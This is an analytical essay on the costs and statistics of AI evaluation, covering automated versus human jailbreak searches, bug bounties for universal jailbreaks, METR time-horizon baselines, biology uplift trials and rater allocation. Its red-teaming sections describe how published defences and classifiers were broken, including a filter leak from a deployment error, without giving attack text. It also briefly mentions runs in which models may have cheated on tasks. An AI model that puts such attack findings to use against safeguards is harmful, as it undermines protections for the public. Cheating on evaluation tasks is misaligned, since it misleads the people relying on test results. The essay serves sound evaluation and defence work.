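Software can attempt attacks faster than people can. The best evidence on whether it also finds as much comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which compared an automated search with a contest of more than 500 people on the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

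The search did about as well as a very strong contestant, but worse than a few hundred contestants combined. This may understate its ability, because it ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped a lot. Comparing effort fairly is even harder, because a person makes fewer attempts and makes them more slowly, so neither the number of attempts nor the time taken is a common measure.

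*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that among users of Crucible, a collection of AI security challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But users chose whether to automate, and only 3% to 5% did. People who can write an attack program may well be better attackers anyway, so the gap probably overstates how much automation would help everyone else.

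In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI isolated one human contribution, the choice of which known techniques to combine. It assembled 67 components of known attacks. Software generated 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The researchers called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

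| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's success rate was 12 times that of random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert mostly hit the same weak points. The expert's combinations did work across more areas. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, attributes this to people being better at recognising patterns that generalise.

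This experiment could not measure what people contribute by inventing attacks, because the expert and the software used the same components. Most of those components came from techniques that people had already published or shared online. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the output of their own search. That search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far behind today's models, so people's advantage in inventing new attacks may have narrowed since.

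People also have to decide whether an apparently successful attack is real. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 attempts and found 89% agreement. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. An evaluator who relied on it alone would make models look safer than they are.

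The human labels were also limited because the labellers were red-teamers without specialist knowledge of the subjects. They judged whether an answer was detailed enough for an expert to assess, but it takes a chemist or biologist to judge whether the answer was correct and would help someone cause harm. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it. It also warns that careless automation could limit the development of human expertise, which would be a problem if, as Fredrikson says, skilled attackers are already getting scarcer.

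### When nobody breaks the system

Anthropic's system went through 4,720 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but a public follow-up in February 2025 suggests caution in concluding that it was safe. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system in about a week. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The two tests are not exactly comparable, since the first used ten questions and a prototype that refused substantially more requests than later versions.

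Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of old attacks or automated searches with limited computing power, so they gave little evidence of how the defences would perform against a determined attacker.

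Total hours of red-teaming are a poor guide to how thorough the testing was unless the testers are skilled, so an evaluator who reports only the total leaves out the most important information. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and skilled testers would find it about once in every 1,000 hours. The chance that they would miss it in 4,720 hours is e^(−4.72), or less than 1%. If skilled testers worked only a tenth of those hours, the chance of missing it would be e^(−0.472), or 62%.

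*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later version of Anthropic's system, deals with part of this problem. It counts red-teaming queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because others may have joined the bounty programme for the free access. This excludes people who weren't really attacking the system, but not those who attacked it badly.

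A bounty's results also depend on how it defines success. In the original bounty, no report answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model, and under a stricter standard nobody answered more than six. The developer and blogger Simon Willison objected that an attack that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers at nearly every step. Their argument is good when applied to such long projects, but weak where a single answer could do serious damage.

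Sharma and colleagues also excluded a report that initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The attack had worked because a deployment error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Excluding it was reasonable in a study of the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the error.

Finally, the absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that a system is secure if outsiders have little reason to report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who discover jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies. This objection applies more to products already in use than to invited bounties, which give participants somewhere to report and a reward for doing so.

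### A bounty as a lower bound

A bounty has an advantage over most private tests because it puts a public price on failure. If a qualified person could break a system with $3,000 of work, a $15,000 prize would offer a profit of $12,000. When nobody claims the prize, outsiders have some reason to think an attack would cost more than the prize is worth. The company can then raise the prize to test a stronger claim. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system. Top payouts for security flaws are now much higher. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI will pay that amount for exceptional critical findings.

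An attack may cost less than $15,000 to find even if a $15,000 bounty for it goes unclaimed, because testers have to decide whether to start before they know whether they will succeed. If B is the prize and q is a tester's estimated chance of winning it, the work is worth doing for money only if it costs less than q × B. With a 10% chance of winning $15,000, that limit is $1,500, or about 16 hours at $95 an hour. An attack that took $5,000 of work to find could therefore remain undiscovered, even if many qualified people knew about the prize.

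The bound is weaker still if the best attackers were not invited or preferred to keep their methods for later use. It may also be too low to be reassuring, since a government or criminal group might be willing to spend ten times the prize. Once someone finds and shares an attack, the next person may pay almost nothing to use it.

FAR.AI estimates a lower bound differently, by calculating what an attacker would spend using FAR.AI's random-search toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and at more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. FAR.AI says that the higher figure does not certify safety and that neither figure is a market price. An attacker with a new idea might spend much less than $14,000. But the same method produced costs that differed by a factor of more than 240 between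 models, and Timm and colleagues found that other ways of calculating the cost changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking. The figures are much better evidence of which models are harder to break than of what a capable attacker would spend to break a particular model.

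## Human baselines and uplift trials

A human baseline usually costs more than a rating, because the evaluator pays someone to do a whole task instead of judging an attempt at it. An uplift trial tends to cost more still, since it needs enough people in each group to separate the effect of AI from ordinary differences in skill. Both become more expensive as models take on longer tasks.

### From working hours to a time horizon

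METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human baselines to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

METR first timed contractors as they attempted the tasks. The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. Some tasks take seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Others take a working day, such as making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

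METR then sets the length of each task to the geometric mean of the successful times:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If three people take 4, 10 and 25 hours, the geometric mean is 10 hours and the ordinary average is 13. The geometric mean stops one very slow person from dominating the result. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would have made its estimated task lengths about 25% longer.

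Finally, each model attempts every task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. A model with an 8-hour horizon and a β of 1 would succeed on 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the work is for people, not how long the model runs. Models usually finish much faster than people.

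The measured time horizon depends heavily on who does the baselines. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work for a capable newcomer than for someone who already knows the project.

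### The price of longer tasks

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. At Mercor's average rate of $95 an hour, that time would cost about $240,000. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview published in January 2026, METR researcher David Rein roughly estimated that baselines for the main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said that creating the tasks cost more, but that baselines could become the main expense if tasks took weeks or months.

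Suppose an evaluator wants baselines for 30 new tasks of 16 hours each, with three attempts per task at $150 an hour. The baselines would cost 30 × 3 × 16 × $150, or $216,000. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the evaluator would need tasks about 10 times as long (2^(12/3.6)) a year later to keep pace with the models.

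| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per attempt | 16 | 161 | 1,625 |
| Total hours for 90 attempts | 1,440 | 14,500 | 146,000 |
| Cost at $150 an hour | $216,000 | $2.2 million | $21.9 million |

The numbers of tasks and attempts, the starting length and the pay are illustrative, and the trend may not continue. But the tenfold growth in a year depends only on the doubling time.

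Time could become a tighter limit than money. A contractor working 40 hours a week would need about 41 weeks to finish one task in the last column. If the trend continued, time horizons would grow about sixfold before the first result came in. The $2.2 million in the middle column, by contrast, is about half of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. A large AI company could easily afford it, though a small non-profit might not.

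The example also assumes that every attempt succeeds. On METR's two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If half of the attempts in the example failed, about four of the 30 tasks would have no successful attempt to time, even with three attempts at each.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses a METR colleague's proposal to measure how long a large team would take to complete a month-long software project. Most such projects can be divided among several people, so this would produce results sooner. It would not reduce the cost, because five people working for a week cost as much as one person working for five weeks.

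### Estimates in place of timed work

METR has avoided some of these costs by estimating how long some tasks would take people instead of timing them. Kwa and colleagues had timed human attempts for 148 of their 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates for the other 21. Estimates are more common for long tasks, where timing people costs the most.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared estimates of task length with the times of people who later completed the same tasks. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, while the same share of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3. METR treats the errors as independent and proportional to task length, so averaging several people's times reduces the error. The table applies METR's error model to a 16-hour task at $150 an hour.

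| Basis for the task's length | Factor within which 80% of results fall | Contractor pay |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 3.8 | None |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 | $2,400 |
| Three successful attempts | 1.8 | $7,200 |
| Ten successful attempts | 1.4 | $24,000 |

One timed attempt is only modestly better than an estimate, so METR's decision to estimate some task lengths was reasonable. However, the comparison may make the estimates look better than they are, because it covers only tasks that somebody later completed, and the tasks nobody completed are probably harder to estimate.

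These errors don't cancel out, because the longest tasks on a list tend to include those whose length somebody overestimated. This makes the best models' horizons look too long. METR's rough correction would shorten them by about 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

By early 2026, METR was also running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Its set had 19 software tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to Cotra. The model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On May 8, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

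METR's November 2026 update added harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. The update also included more open-ended work. METR researchers scored evaluations that models had designed and considered none useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

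METR can reuse a human baseline across models, but human scoring of open-ended work has to be paid for again with each model, as with GDPval. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs per model. If each run needed an hour of expert reading at $150, scoring would cost $150,000 per model. Scoring two models would then cost $300,000, more than the $216,000 for baselines in the earlier example. METR could reduce this cost by scoring only a sample of the runs.

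Even automatically scored tasks need some human work. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several people review runs in which the model may have cheated.

### What cheap baselines do to the results

METR's standard analysis treats the time humans need for each task as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in those times, which made the confidence intervals for models' time horizons 14% wider.

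The effect is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from having few tasks. In its March note, METR considered the choice of tasks more important than any of its modelling decisions. An evaluator who wants a narrower interval should therefore usually spend the next dollar on a new task rather than on more attempts at existing ones, unless the new task is too expensive to build.

Failed human attempts matter more. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task takes them more than ten hours, but METR's method discards that information. The remaining times come disproportionately from people who found the task easy, so the task looks shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, models' time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

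METR left out the failed attempts because many contractors seemed to fail from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise, which is weak evidence of how hard the task would be for a model. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to something more lucrative. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon in the same way as a model's and got about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

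Counting failures would lengthen the best models' horizons, while METR's correction for noisy task lengths would shorten them. The two adjustments might roughly cancel out, but neither is precise enough for us to rely on that.

A systematic error in the human times would distort the results more. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure from November could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Rein said in the AXRP interview that METR would become much more concerned at around 40 hours, so an error of this size could affect a judgement about safety.

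The trend is much more reliable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every recorded task length were twice the true length, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. If a task that takes t hours is recorded as taking t^k hours, the measured doubling time is the true one divided by k. With k = 1.1, one-hour tasks have the right length and 100-hour tasks look 58% too long, so a true doubling time of 3.6 months would be measured as 3.3. Such an error could also arise if stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, which would make the hardest tasks look too short and progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

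Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, a problem that more baselines would not fix. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

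Time spent on instructions may be part of the explanation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Timing more people would measure that overhead more precisely but wouldn't remove it. Fithian recommends publishing plots of human time against AI difficulty alongside the horizons, which would cost almost nothing.

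### Fewer and better experts

Some evaluators spend their budget on a few well-qualified people. Each human attempt at *TasteVal*, the test of research judgement described earlier, cost an average of $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour, computing and AI use. If each of its 24 experts made one attempt, the baselines cost about $219,000.

TasteVal's eight tasks took an average of 30 hours each to build, which would cost about $28,600 in total at the same hourly rate. The baselines probably cost several times as much as the tasks, the reverse of what Rein described at METR. This is to be expected when each baseline attempt takes an expert many hours.

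Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, about 1/32 as much as a person. The expert baseline used an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as the model needed to match it (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That interval comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it does not fully account for chance in which experts took part.

Luck in recruiting experts matters because TasteVal keeps only the best human attempt on each task. If the experts are a random sample of their profession, the chance that at least one is in the top quarter is 44% with two experts, 58% with three, and 94% with ten. Recruiting more experts would therefore make the baseline more reliable and harder for a model to beat.

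*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recruited more people for much less money. Its three tasks, which include writing code for a laboratory robot, measure biological skills that could be misused. Participants needed a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, plus at least one year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished.

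| | TasteVal | ABC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per task | At least 2 | 9 to 13 scored |
| Cost of one human attempt | $9,123 on average, including computing | $200 in pay |
| Time limit | 120 hours, including waiting for experiments | 5 hours |
| Main human comparison | Best attempt on each task | Median and mean scores |

ABC-Bench would have paid $6,800 for its 34 scored attempts, before recruitment and platform fees. This is good value, but the results need careful interpretation. The experts averaged only 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, and every model tested beat the median expert on all three. Many of the experts may have run out of time, since they worked for a total of 175 hours, close to what they would have worked if every attempt had lasted the full five hours allowed.

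The pay of $200 for five hours also comes to $40 an hour, below the $50 that Prolific recommended for biologists. The results are good evidence that models can beat typical qualified people working for an afternoon, but much weaker evidence of how models compare with a specialist who has a week. A TasteVal-style baseline would test that comparison better, though at these prices one attempt would cost as much as 45 at ABC-Bench.

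Both teams also had to keep the experts from using AI in ways that would spoil the comparison. Liu and colleagues used screenshots from the hiring platform Upwork and compared submissions with models' answers. TasteVal let its experts use AI for coding, but not to design experiments or interpret the results.

### Trials of what people can do with AI

Uplift trials often address the real concern about misuse more directly than baselines do. A model might correctly describe every step of a procedure and still be little help to a beginner who cannot tell when something has gone wrong.

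Asking people whether AI helped would be cheaper, but their answers can be badly wrong. In the AXRP interview, Rein described an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%, and the developers judged the effect very poorly.

Trials need many people because each person who passes or fails provides little information. If a share p₁ of people succeed without AI and p₂ succeed with it, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

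n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes that 5% of participants succeed without AI and that each participant costs $1,000, for example 40 hours at $25 an hour. Laboratory space, materials and supervision would cost extra.

| Success rate with AI | People needed in total | Participants' pay |
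|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 145 | $145,000 |
| 15% | About 274 | $274,000 |
| 10% | About 862 | $862,000 |

Detecting a doubling of the success rate costs about six times as much as detecting a quadrupling, so a trial with a modest budget could miss an increase that would matter a great deal for safety.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run between June and August 2025. In it, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled part of the process of making a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly gave them either AI models or only the internet. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

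In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in the internet group's favour to 6 points in the AI group's favour, though the usual formula, used here, is rough when so few people succeed.

The results on individual tasks were less reassuring for safety, because the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the AI models of mid-2025, but it is consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. Narrowing that range would take many more novices, or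 tasks on which more of them succeed.

### Results about last year's models

Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and their paper appeared in February 2026. GPT-5, which METR added to its results page in August 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Opus 4.6, added the following February, has one of about 12 hours. Software skill is not the same as helping a beginner in a laboratory, but the models in the trial were much weaker than those on sale when the paper appeared.

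Some delay is unavoidable because researchers have to choose the models before they start, give every participant the same tools, wait for people to finish, and analyse and write up the results. If capabilities double every D months and publication comes L months after the choice of models, the newest models will by then be 2^(L/D) times as capable as the ones tested. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a delay of eight months, that factor is 4.7.

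Null results from uplift trials become outdated faster than positive ones. If a trial finds that a model greatly helps novices, newer models will probably help at least as much, unless their safeguards are better. But a trial that finds no effect gives little reassurance about a model released six months later. This is a problem for developers, who most want to use uplift trials to show that a new model is safe.

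A smaller, faster design could help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up.

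Measuring how fast the script runs gives more information per person than recording success or failure. Using one task also removes differences in difficulty between tasks, so the trial can be smaller. At $150 an hour, eight hours of a participant's time would cost $1,200. However, a 1.8-fold speed-up on one optimisation task may not generalise, because the speed-up on the rest of a researcher's work could be much larger or smaller.

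The pilot also doesn't show how much Fable 5 helps compared with having no AI. An evaluator could link a series of such trials, each comparing a new model with the previous one. Speed-ups of 1.8 and 1.5 times would then suggest a combined speed-up of 2.7 times, although the uncertainty would grow with each trial. Even the pilot was slightly out of date when published, since TasteVal had already tested Fable 5.1.

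## How many items, which items and how many raters

An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy one rating for each of many items or several ratings for each of a few. The evaluator can also look for items that are more informative than a random sample. Buying too many ratings per item can double the cost of reaching a given precision, and choosing items badly can cause an error that adding more items won't remove.

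### Differences between items and between raters

Scores vary because some items are worse than others and because raters disagree about the same item. Imagine that a very large pool of raters marked every item, which would give each item an average mark. The variance of those averages from one item to the next is v_item. The variance of individual ratings around their own item's average, averaged over all items, is v_rater. If an evaluator draws n items at random and buys k independent ratings of each, the variance of the overall mean is:

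variance of the mean = (v_item + v_rater / k) / n

Extra raters reduce only the part that comes from disagreement, whereas extra items reduce both parts.

A small pilot gives a rough estimate of v_rater and v_item. Suppose marks are yes or no and two people rate each item. If a share f of the rater pool would call an item a failure, a single rating of it has variance f(1 − f), and two raters disagree about it with probability 2f(1 − f). So v_rater is half the disagreement rate, and v_item is the total variance of a single rating, p(1 − p), minus v_rater. With a 10% failure rate and raters who disagree on 9% of items, both variances are 0.045. At the earlier crowd price of 63 cents per usable rating, a pilot with two ratings on each of 100 items would cost $126, excluding set-up.

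Equal rater and item variances are realistic. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected 10,000 judgements of machine-written summaries and answers through Mechanical Turk for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They found that v_rater was 1.00 times v_item for the overall quality of summaries and 0.95 times v_item for the correctness of answers.

They also had workers correct a summary instead of rating it, and used the amount of editing as the score. This cut the ratio to 0.36 but raised the price from about 15 cents to 40. The evaluator would need 32% fewer judgements for the same precision relative to the spread between items, but the total cost would still be about 80% higher.

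### The best number of raters per item

The table shows three ways to spend 864 ratings when the failure rate is 10% and the two variances are equal.

| Raters per item | Items | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 | ±2.0 points |
| 3 | 288 | ±2.8 points |
| 9 | 96 | ±4.5 points |

Getting back to a 2-point margin with three raters per item would take 576 items and 1,728 ratings, twice as many ratings as with one rater per item.

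This comparison leaves out the cost of the items themselves. If each item costs c_item to obtain and each rating costs c_rating, the whole evaluation costs n × (c_item + k × c_rating). Multiplying this by the variance cancels n and leaves a measure of what precision costs:

(v_item + v_rater / k) × (c_item + k × c_rating)

When multiplied out, only two terms depend on k. One is k × v_item × c_rating, which grows with more raters, and the other is v_rater × c_item / k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of raters is:

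k = √( (v_rater / v_item) × (c_item / c_rating) )

If items are free, the formula gives zero, so the evaluator should buy one rating per item, the minimum. Short prompts with short answers come close to this case.

Now suppose each item is an agent run that costs $90 in computing, and each rating costs $10. With equal variances, the best number of raters is √9, or 3. The next table shows what $12,000 would buy, again with a 10% failure rate.

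| Raters per run | Runs | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | ±5.4 points |
| 2 | 109 | ±4.9 points |
| 3 | 100 | ±4.8 points |
| 5 | 85 | ±4.9 points |
| 10 | 63 | ±5.5 points |

Two to five raters work about equally well, so a rough estimate of the variances is enough to choose the number. Using only one rater costs more, because matching the precision of three would take 150 runs and $15,000.

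Long agent runs do not always justify more raters, because their logs also take longer to read. If a run costs $90, a comparison costs $108 as described earlier, and the variances are equal, the formula gives 0.9, so one rater is enough.

If each GDPval comparison is a simple win or loss and models win about half, the 71% agreement between graders implies that v_rater is about 1.4 times v_item. GDPval's three graders per output would then be optimal if each extra output cost about 6.5 times as much as a grading, or roughly $600 at $95 an hour. A new task could easily cost that much, since a professional has to write it and others review it. Rerunning a model on an existing task would usually be far cheaper.

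The formula treats every rating as independent, which is wrong if the same few people rate everything. Suppose raters differ in strictness, and the failure rates they would report have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With three raters sharing the work, as in RAND's TwistDNA, the average failure rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, however many logs they read. With 30 raters, the standard error would be about 0.5 points.

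*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulates evaluations and finds that they need larger budgets once the simulation accounts for how each rater behaves across items. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on a set of comments rated for toxicity. Dividing the same number of ratings among more people is a cheaper way to reduce the effect of individual raters' habits, although each new expert adds recruitment and training costs.

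### One label or several

Benchmark designers often buy three to five labels per item and keep the majority's answer. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that this is usually wasteful if the aim is to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate at sorting items into two categories, such as toxic and not toxic. The proof covers large budgets, and an exact calculation of nearly five billion cases with smaller budgets also favoured one label per item every time.

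To see why, suppose each label is correct with probability q. On items where the two classifiers differ, a correct label favours the better one and a wrong label favours the worse one, so the average signal from an item is proportional to 2q − 1. If q is 80%, the signal is 0.6. A majority of three raters is correct 89.6% of the time, which raises the signal to 0.792, or 1.32 times as much. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √3, or about 1.73. For any q above one half, a majority of three multiplies the signal by at most 1.5.

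Results from real raters support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that studies with one rating per document consistently gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings for each of half as many documents.

Dorner and Hardt make exceptions, including when items are expensive and when label errors favour the worse classifier. The second can happen if the classifier's developer trained it on part of the test set and it learned the mistakes in the labels. Labelling more items once each could then make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking, while voting among several labels per item could correct it.

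The most important exception for safety is when the evaluator wants to measure the failure rate itself. Suppose a model fails on 10% of items and each rater independently mislabels 10% of them. Single labels would on average give a failure rate of 18%, because mistakes on the many safe items outnumber mistakes on the few unsafe ones. A majority of three would give about 12%, and a majority of five about 11%. A model that truly fails 20% of the time would score 26% with single labels, so single labels would still rank the two models correctly even though both rates are too high.

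Averaging the ratings would still give 18% with any number of raters. Voting helps, but only when the raters' mistakes are independent. If unclear instructions mislead everyone, the evaluator should rewrite them. To find such problems, Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample at the start, then switching to one label per item.

### When disagreement is the result

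Google researchers Korn and Welty seem to give the opposite advice. They argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their advice rests on simulations in *Forest vs Tree*, where Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted statistical distributions to five sets of human ratings. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as the raters' and another with noise added, and looked for the cheapest mix of items and raters that could distinguish the two.

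The answer depended on the measure used to score the models. One measure, accuracy, checks whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Another, total variation, compares the full spread of answers, so a model does well on a divisive item only if its answers are split in the same way as the raters' answers. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the models when the noise level was 30%, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

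| Ratings of | Matching the majority | Matching the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 rater per item | 500 ratings, 80 raters per item |
| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 raters per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 raters per item |

When models are scored against the majority's answer, these results largely agree with Dorner and Hardt. The exception among the five datasets was a question about job-related tweets with 12 possible answers, where 100 raters per item worked best. Most of the apparent dispute arises because Dorner and Hardt treat disagreement among raters as noise around a correct answer, while the total variation measure scores a model partly on how well it reproduces that disagreement.

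Using very high numbers of raters requires more caution. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight items. This works in the simulation because the noise affects every item, so examining any few of them closely reveals it. A real model might behave normally on 95% of prompts and badly on the rest, and eight random prompts would then miss the problem about two-thirds of the time.

The best number also depended on the statistic. For the spread of opinion in the same three datasets, 5 to 7 raters per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals. Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations against newly collected ratings because their lab could not afford to. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons more reproducible, but it too relied on simulated responses.

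Disagreement is worth measuring when the property being rated depends on how people react. If 40% of raters find a chatbot's joke about a religion harmful, a developer with users in many countries should want to know, even if most raters find it acceptable. But if two chemists disagree about whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work, at least one of them is wrong, and the evaluator needs a better-qualified chemist or a more careful check.

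The cost depends on how much detail the evaluator wants. Two raters per item are enough to estimate how often people disagree across a whole test. Finding out which items divide people is much more expensive, because it can take 96 ratings to estimate the share who object to a single item to within 10 points. At the prices given earlier, that would cost about $60 per item with crowd raters and $3,800 with physicians. A random draw of 96 people would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 10% of the pool, so an evaluator who also wants that group's views would do better to recruit its members separately.

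### Choosing more informative items

A question that every model answers correctly costs as much to score as any other but does nothing to distinguish the models. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, offers a way to find better questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

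P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. In a safety test, a "correct" answer could be a safe one.

An item provides a² × P × (1 − P) units of information about a model's ability, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. If a is 1, an item that matches the model's ability provides 0.25 units. An item three units too easy, which the model gets right 95% of the time, provides 0.045. An evaluator would need five or six of these easy items to learn as much as from one that matches.

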